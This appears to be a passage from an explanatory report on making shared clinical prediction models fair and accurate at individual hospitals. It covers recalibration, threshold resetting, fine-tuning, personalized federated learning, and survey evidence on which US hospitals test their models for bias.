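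| | Diabetes records, ordinary | Diabetes records, corrected | Medicare claims, ordinary | Medicare claims, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.648 | 0.640 | 0.798 | 0.796 |
| Demographic parity difference (0 is equal) | 0.206 | 0.124 | 0.693 | 0.730 |
| Equalized odds ratio (1 is equal) | 0.444 | 0.291 | 0.656 | 0.625 |

The demographic parity (or statistical parity) difference is the largest gap between racial groups in the share of patients flagged. The equalized odds ratio here is the lowest group's detection rate divided by the highest group's. On records from 130 US hospitals, the correction improved the demographic parity difference but worsened the equalized odds ratio, though the 95% intervals for the ratio overlap widely (0.222 to 0.685 and 0.097 to 0.545). On synthetic Medicare claims, neither measure improved.

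A likely explanation for the split result is that the corrected model flagged fewer patients overall, which shrinks differences in the share flagged without making detection more equal. Both diabetes models also greatly overestimated risk. Their Brier scores (the average squared error of the predicted probabilities) were 0.231 and 0.213, whereas giving every patient the average readmission rate of 11% would score about 0.10. The study combined weighting with missingness inputs, so their separate effects are unknown. The diabetes data also have no hospital identifiers, so the study could not test whether the correction reduced differences between the 130 hospitals.

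### How often these methods reach hospitals

Mir, Abbas and Lee (2026), in *Federated Learning in Healthcare Ethics*, reviewed 38 federated studies from 2020 to 2024 that discussed ethical issues, 32 of which addressed fairness. The reviewers report that methods for evening out performance between clients reduced the variation by 40% to 60%. Methods aimed at patient groups reduced disparities by 30% to 70% and often lowered accuracy by 2% to 8%. These ranges combine different measures and datasets, so they are a poor guide to how much a particular hospital would gain.

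Only five of the 38 studies that Mir and colleagues reviewed (13%) reported real clinical deployment. They also describe these five as real-world validation, so some may never have influenced patients' care, and they do not report how many used a fairness correction. The share among all federated health studies is probably lower, because the reviewers excluded 74 papers for lacking clinical validation. One obstacle to deployment is finding partners. The FairFML researchers simulated their sites because they had no suitable collaborators for a real federation.

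## Should each hospital adapt the shared model to its own patients?

Each hospital should usually adapt the shared model, but how much depends on how many of its patients have known outcomes. A small hospital may be able to correct only one number reliably, while a hospital with thousands of patients can retrain the whole model. The main studies measure accuracy for whole hospitals, so there is much less evidence on whether adaptation makes a model fairer among patients within a hospital.

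| Method | What changes | What the hospital needs | Can the ranking of patients change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intercept correction | One number | Its outcome rate, or past predictions and outcomes | No |
| Platt scaling | Two numbers | Past predictions and outcomes for many patients | No |
| Local threshold | The alarm cutoff | Past predictions for enough patients with the outcome | No |
| Fine-tuning | The model's own numbers | Full records, the model itself and technical staff | Yes |
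| Personalized federated learning | A separate model for each hospital | The same, plus a place in a federation | Yes |

### Correcting one number

Suppose developers build a model at a hospital where 10% of patients die, and a hospital where 5% die adopts it. The odds of death are 0.10/0.90 = 0.111 at the first hospital and 0.05/0.95 = 0.0526 at the second. Intercept correction multiplies every patient's predicted odds by 0.0526/0.111 = 0.474. A predicted risk of 20% means odds of 0.25, which become 0.118, a risk of 10.6%. A predicted risk of 50% becomes 32%. In a logistic regression, this lowers the baseline, a, by 0.75.

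This formula assumes that only prevalence differs, as in strict prevalence shift. If the second hospital has fewer deaths because its patients are younger, the correction makes the predictions worse. For example, a model might correctly give patients under 65 a 5% risk of death and older patients a 15% risk, after being built at a hospital where half the patients are older. At a hospital that treats only patients under 65, 5% die and the model is already right, but the correction would cut their predicted risk to 2.4%.

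A safer version uses the hospital's own outcomes. Staff add up the predicted risks of past patients and shift the model's intercept until the total matches the number who died. In the example with younger patients, the total already matches, so nothing changes. The correction is still imprecise when deaths are few. A hospital with 50 deaths among 1,000 patients can only estimate that its true death rate is between about 3.7% and 6.5%.

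Neither version can correct unequal errors between groups. In the earlier example, a blood result means a 10% risk of death for men and 20% for women, and a model that leaves out sex predicts 13.5% for everyone with that result. At hospital C, where 70% of patients are women, 17% of patients with this result die, so the correction raises the prediction to 17%. The prediction for women goes from 6.5 points too low to 3 points too low, but the prediction for men goes from 3.5 points too high to 7 points too high. The two errors still differ by 10 points because men and women with the same result still get the same prediction.

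The correction also keeps patients in the same order, so a model that ranks women less accurately than men will still do so. The correction can change each group's false negative rate by moving patients across a fixed alarm threshold, but this could either widen or narrow the gap between groups. A hospital could fit a separate correction for each group if its data included enough deaths in each.

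### Correcting two numbers with too few patients

Platt scaling adds a slope:

log odds (corrected) = α + β × log odds (predicted)

The slope matters when a model's high predictions are too high but its low ones are about right, because a single multiplier can't correct the high ones without also changing the low ones. Brown, Malin and Davis (2026), in *Community medical centers struggle to produce well-calibrated clinical prediction models*, found α = −1.09 and β = 0.62 for an intensive care model at one group of northeastern hospitals. With those values, recalibration keeps a predicted 5% at about 5% but lowers a predicted 50% to 25%.

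Many hospitals have too few patients to estimate the two numbers reliably. Brown and colleagues examined the LACE+ index, which predicts unplanned readmission or death within 30 days, at an urban academic hospital in Tennessee and two mostly rural hospitals in its network. They compared the average number of records available over three years of data with the number a statistical guideline recommends.

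| | AUROC | Records needed | Records available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Academic hospital | 0.63 | 14,244 | 42,303 |
| First rural hospital | 0.68 | 16,461 | 3,187 |
| Second rural hospital | 0.56 | 15,299 | 905 |

Even at their 2024 patient numbers, one rural hospital would need about three and a half years to collect enough records, and the other almost ten. The requirement is probably this high because LACE+ is a weak predictor. Its predictions are bunched together, which makes a slope hard to estimate. Under the guideline, a better model for predicting death in intensive care needed roughly 3,400 to 7,000 records.

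A correction fitted at the academic hospital left the shared model worse calibrated at the rural hospitals than at the academic one. Fitting the correction on all three hospitals' records hardly helped, since the academic hospital supplied 88% to 97% of them. Fitting it on only each rural hospital's own records brought calibration closer to ideal on average but made it more variable.

Brown and colleagues then used eICU to test whether extra data could make up the shortfall. They merged hospitals of similar size within a region into four "sites", trained a model at the main one, and corrected it for the others. In one approach, they trained a *synthetic data generator*, which produces artificial records that resemble real ones, on all four sites' data and used it to generate records typical of the small site. The table shows the distance from perfect calibration, √(α² + (β − 1)²), measured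 on later patients at the four smaller sites that fell short of the guideline. Lower is better.

| Records used for the correction | Northeast 1 | Northeast 2 | Northeast 3 | South 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main site's | 0.90 | 1.07 | 0.98 | 0.20 |
| All sites' | 0.51 | 0.61 | 0.60 | 0.16 |
| The site's own | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.77 |
| The site's own, with copies to reach the guideline | 0.23 | 0.22 | 0.52 | 0.78 |
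| Synthetic (best of three generators) | 0.32 | 0.31 | 0.53 | 0.39 |

At the three northeastern sites, the sites' own records worked best, and synthetic records beat the main site's correction. At the southern site, all sites' records worked best, and synthetic records beat the site's own records but not the main site's. Copying records made almost no difference, as expected, since copies add no new information. Brown and colleagues report that a mixture of synthetic and copied records did best at the third northeastern site. When they drew individual hospitals at random instead of merging them, synthetic records came first at several, but led by only 0.01 and 0.08 at the two in the Northeast.

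These sites were also larger than many real hospitals. The smallest southern site had 3,242 records from 2014, whereas eICU hospitals with fewer than 100 beds average 274 stays over two years. A hospital that small would do better to correct only the intercept, an approach Brown and colleagues did not test separately. If 15% of the second rural hospital's 905 patients were readmitted, the hospital could estimate its readmission rate to within about 2.3 percentage points.

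### Resetting the threshold and fine-tuning

A hospital can also leave the predictions unchanged and choose its own alarm threshold. If staff see only the alarm, this can have the same effect as an intercept correction. In the first example, raising an alarm at a corrected risk of 10% is equivalent to raising one at an uncorrected risk of 19%. If doctors read the predicted risk itself, a new threshold does not help, because the risk they see is still wrong.

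Yang, Soltan and Clifton (2022), in *Machine learning generalizability across healthcare settings*, compared the options at the four English NHS trusts later used to test adversarial training. They trained a neural network at one trust to detect COVID-19 from vital signs and blood tests, then used it at the others in three ways: unchanged, with a threshold reset to catch 85% of infections in local records, and after *fine-tuning*, or further training on local patients. Fine-tuning used half of the local training data. The figures for outside models are averages over the models from the other trusts.

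| | Oxford | Portsmouth | Birmingham | Bedfordshire |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infected patients in the test | 2,012 | 384 | 91 | 29 |
| AUROC, outside model unchanged | 0.866 | 0.869 | 0.860 | 0.915 |
| AUROC, outside model fine-tuned | 0.873 | 0.889 | 0.870 | 0.925 |
| AUROC, trust's own model | 0.878 | 0.902 | 0.893 | 0.902 |
| Infections caught, unchanged | 76% | 67% | 71% | 86% |
| Infections caught, local threshold | 80% | 79% | 88% | 86% |
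| Infections caught, fine-tuned | 81% | 80% | 86% | 86% |

Resetting the threshold brought most of the practical gain. At Portsmouth, the model caught about 46 more of the 384 infections after the reset, though a lower threshold also raises more false alarms. Fine-tuning improved the AUROC by 0.007 to 0.020 and hardly changed the share of infections caught.

The three larger trusts, each with more than 10,000 patients, did best with their own models. This agrees with Burkhart and colleagues' later finding that local models caught up with outside ones after roughly 3,000 examples. At Bedfordshire, which had only 1,177 patients, the fine-tuned outside model scored higher than the local one, but 29 infected patients are too few to be sure of the difference.

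Two details make the unchanged models look better than they might be elsewhere. Each trust rescaled its measurements using its own averages and spreads, which is already a mild form of local adaptation. The researchers also stress that when any model ruled out infection, it was right for at least 95.9% of patients. But only 4.4% of Birmingham's test patients were infected, so ruling out infection for everyone there would have been right 95.6% of the time.

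Later results suggest that fine-tuning helps most where hospitals or units differ sharply. In Tertulino and colleagues' 2026 study, fine-tuning improved most methods across the very uneven Boston care units but made almost no difference across the eICU hospitals.

Fine-tuning can also make the network lose what it learned from earlier patients, which Yang and colleagues call catastrophic forgetting. This could matter for fairness. If a hospital treats few Hispanic patients, the shared model learned about them mostly from other hospitals, and local training might erase that knowledge. The study did not test this.

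### Giving each hospital its own model

Personalized federated learning builds adaptation into the shared training, so each hospital finishes with its own model. Some methods share the first layers of a neural network and let each hospital train the last ones, while others group similar hospitals and train a model for each group. Zhang, Esteve-Yagüe and colleagues (2024), in *FedMAP*, treat the shared model as a *prior*, a starting belief that each hospital revises using its own records. Hospital k chooses the model θ_k that minimizes

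F_k(θ_k) + (1/2σ²) ‖θ_k − γ‖²

where γ is the shared model and σ sets how far a hospital may move away from it. FedProx uses the same kind of penalty, but its goal is one shared model, whereas in FedMAP each hospital keeps its own θ_k. In the lactate example, suppose the shared coefficient is 0.60 and σ is 1. Hospital C, whose best value is 1.00, ends at 0.96, and hospital A, whose best value is 0.40, ends at 0.50.

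FedMAP also changes how the server averages the models. It gives more weight to a hospital whose model fits its own data well and stays close to the shared model, rather than weighting hospitals by their number of records. This limits the effect of outliers, but a hospital whose patients are hard to predict could lose influence over the shared model.

In *Building Privacy-and-Security-Focused Federated Learning Infrastructure for Global Multi-Centre Healthcare Research*, Zhang, Kreuter and colleagues (2026) simulated a federation of 25 English blood-donation centers. They used 54,446 real blood samples from 35,315 donors to predict iron deficiency from a routine blood count. Models trained at each center alone had an average AUROC of 0.845, and FedMAP raised the average to 0.872. AUROC rose at 24 of the centers and fell slightly at the other, which had started with the highest score, 0.898.

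The weakest centers gained most, with a correlation of −0.74 between a center's starting score and its gain. This correlation is less informative than it looks because the gain is calculated from the starting score, and a center that scored badly by chance would tend to improve anyway. The narrower spread between centers is better evidence, with the standard deviation of their AUROCs falling from 0.029 to 0.020. The gap between the best and worst regional medians also shrank, from 0.117 to 0.065.

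Pooled training reached the same average, 0.872, so the average gain came from sharing data. The researchers did not run FedAvg, so their comparison cannot show whether giving each center its own model helped.

A second study, *Embedding-Based Federated Learning with Runtime Governance for Iron Deficiency Prediction* (Zhang, Deltadahl and colleagues, 2026), did run FedAvg. It trained across real systems at a hospital in Amsterdam, where 2.8% of the training samples showed iron deficiency, and the English blood service, where 19.5% did. Compared with local training, FedAvg lowered the AUROC at both sites, while FedMAP raised it from 0.947 to 0.959 in Amsterdam and from 0.856 to 0.867 in England.

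The researchers blame FedAvg's weighting by number of records, which favored Amsterdam, but the weights were only about 59% and 41%, so the differences between the patients probably mattered more. FedMAP did not score highest on every measure. In Amsterdam, local training had a slightly higher balanced accuracy (the average of the detection rate and the share of healthy patients correctly cleared), 0.896 against 0.890. The study did not compare FedMAP with FedAvg followed by local fine-tuning, a less demanding alternative that removed most of the differences between methods in the Boston units.

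The Amsterdam data also illustrate how any model adapted to a hospital's own records learns the errors in them. The study defined iron deficiency as a low level of ferritin, a protein that stores iron. But inflammation, which is common in hospital patients, raises ferritin, and doctors often use a higher cutoff for this reason. The study therefore probably counted some patients who lacked iron as healthy, and a model adapted to its records would learn to do the same.

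### Which hospitals can do this work?

All these methods require someone to compare predictions with outcomes. In January 2025, Nong and colleagues published a survey of 2,425 US hospitals in *Health Affairs*. According to *New study analyzes hospitals’ use of AI-assisted predictive tools* (McDill, 2025), 65% of hospitals used predictive models in 2023. Of these, 61% tested them locally for accuracy and 44% for bias.

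*Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025) added a year of data from the same survey series. The table shows what share of the hospitals that use predictive models tested all or most of those models. The 2023 accuracy figure differs slightly from Nong and colleagues' figure.

| | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Tested for accuracy, all hospitals | 63% | 71% |
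| Independent hospitals | 44% | 41% |
| Members of a hospital system | 66% | 76% |
| Tested for bias, all hospitals | 44% | 57% |
| Independent hospitals | 30% | 31% |
| Members of a hospital system | 46% | 62% |

Nearly all the improvement came from hospitals in larger systems, so the gap between them and independent hospitals in testing for bias grew from 16 percentage points to 31. Independent hospitals were also much less likely to use predictive models (37% against 86%). Multiplying the rates of use and testing suggests that only about one in nine independent hospitals both used such models and tested most of them for bias, compared with about half of system members.

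The higher figures for system members may overstate how much local testing they do. The survey question covered tests on data from "your hospital or health system", so a small hospital could answer yes even if its system had tested the model mostly on patients at the main hospital. Brown and colleagues' results show why such testing is not enough. The survey also relies on hospitals' own reports, only about half of those invited in 2024 responded, and it did not cover whether anyone corrected a model after testing it.

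Richwine, Everson and Nong (2026) analyzed the 2025 survey in *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* but gave no new figures on testing. They found that 69% of hospitals used predictive AI. Among those hospitals, system members were 43 percentage points more likely than independent ones to have built some of their own models, after adjustment for size, finances and other characteristics.

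### Does local adaptation favor rich hospitals?

The objection is that if good performance depends on local adaptation, patients at hospitals with data and technical staff will get better predictions than patients elsewhere. In Tradeoffs' *Lots of hospitals using AI, few testing for bias* (2025), Nong says that hospitals with few resources must either use AI tools they cannot check or avoid AI and lose whatever benefit it offers. She accepts that avoiding AI could protect patients if the models are bad.

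One reply is that not adapting a shared model is not neutral either, because it leaves small hospitals with a model built mostly for other hospitals' patients.

Small hospitals could also have someone else do the work. Nong points to the regional extension centers that helped hospitals and clinics with few resources adopt electronic records, and suggests similar support for testing AI. Such a center or the model's supplier could fit an intercept correction from counts of patients and deaths in each band of predicted risk, without seeing individual records. Most hospitals that use predictive models already get some of them from their record-software company, which could offer the correction as a standard service.

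Brown and colleagues suggest that large hospitals could do the computing for smaller ones in their network. This would not help independent hospitals, which test their models least. Richwine and colleagues mention a federal rural health care program that might fund those hospitals.

The gains at the weakest blood-donation centers offer some support for a third reply, that adaptation within a federation can narrow gaps between sites. But all 25 centers belonged to one national service, and one research team ran the simulation for them. In a real federation, each hospital would need staff to install the software, obtain approvals and keep its data in the agreed format, so the hospitals that would benefit most could find it hardest to join.
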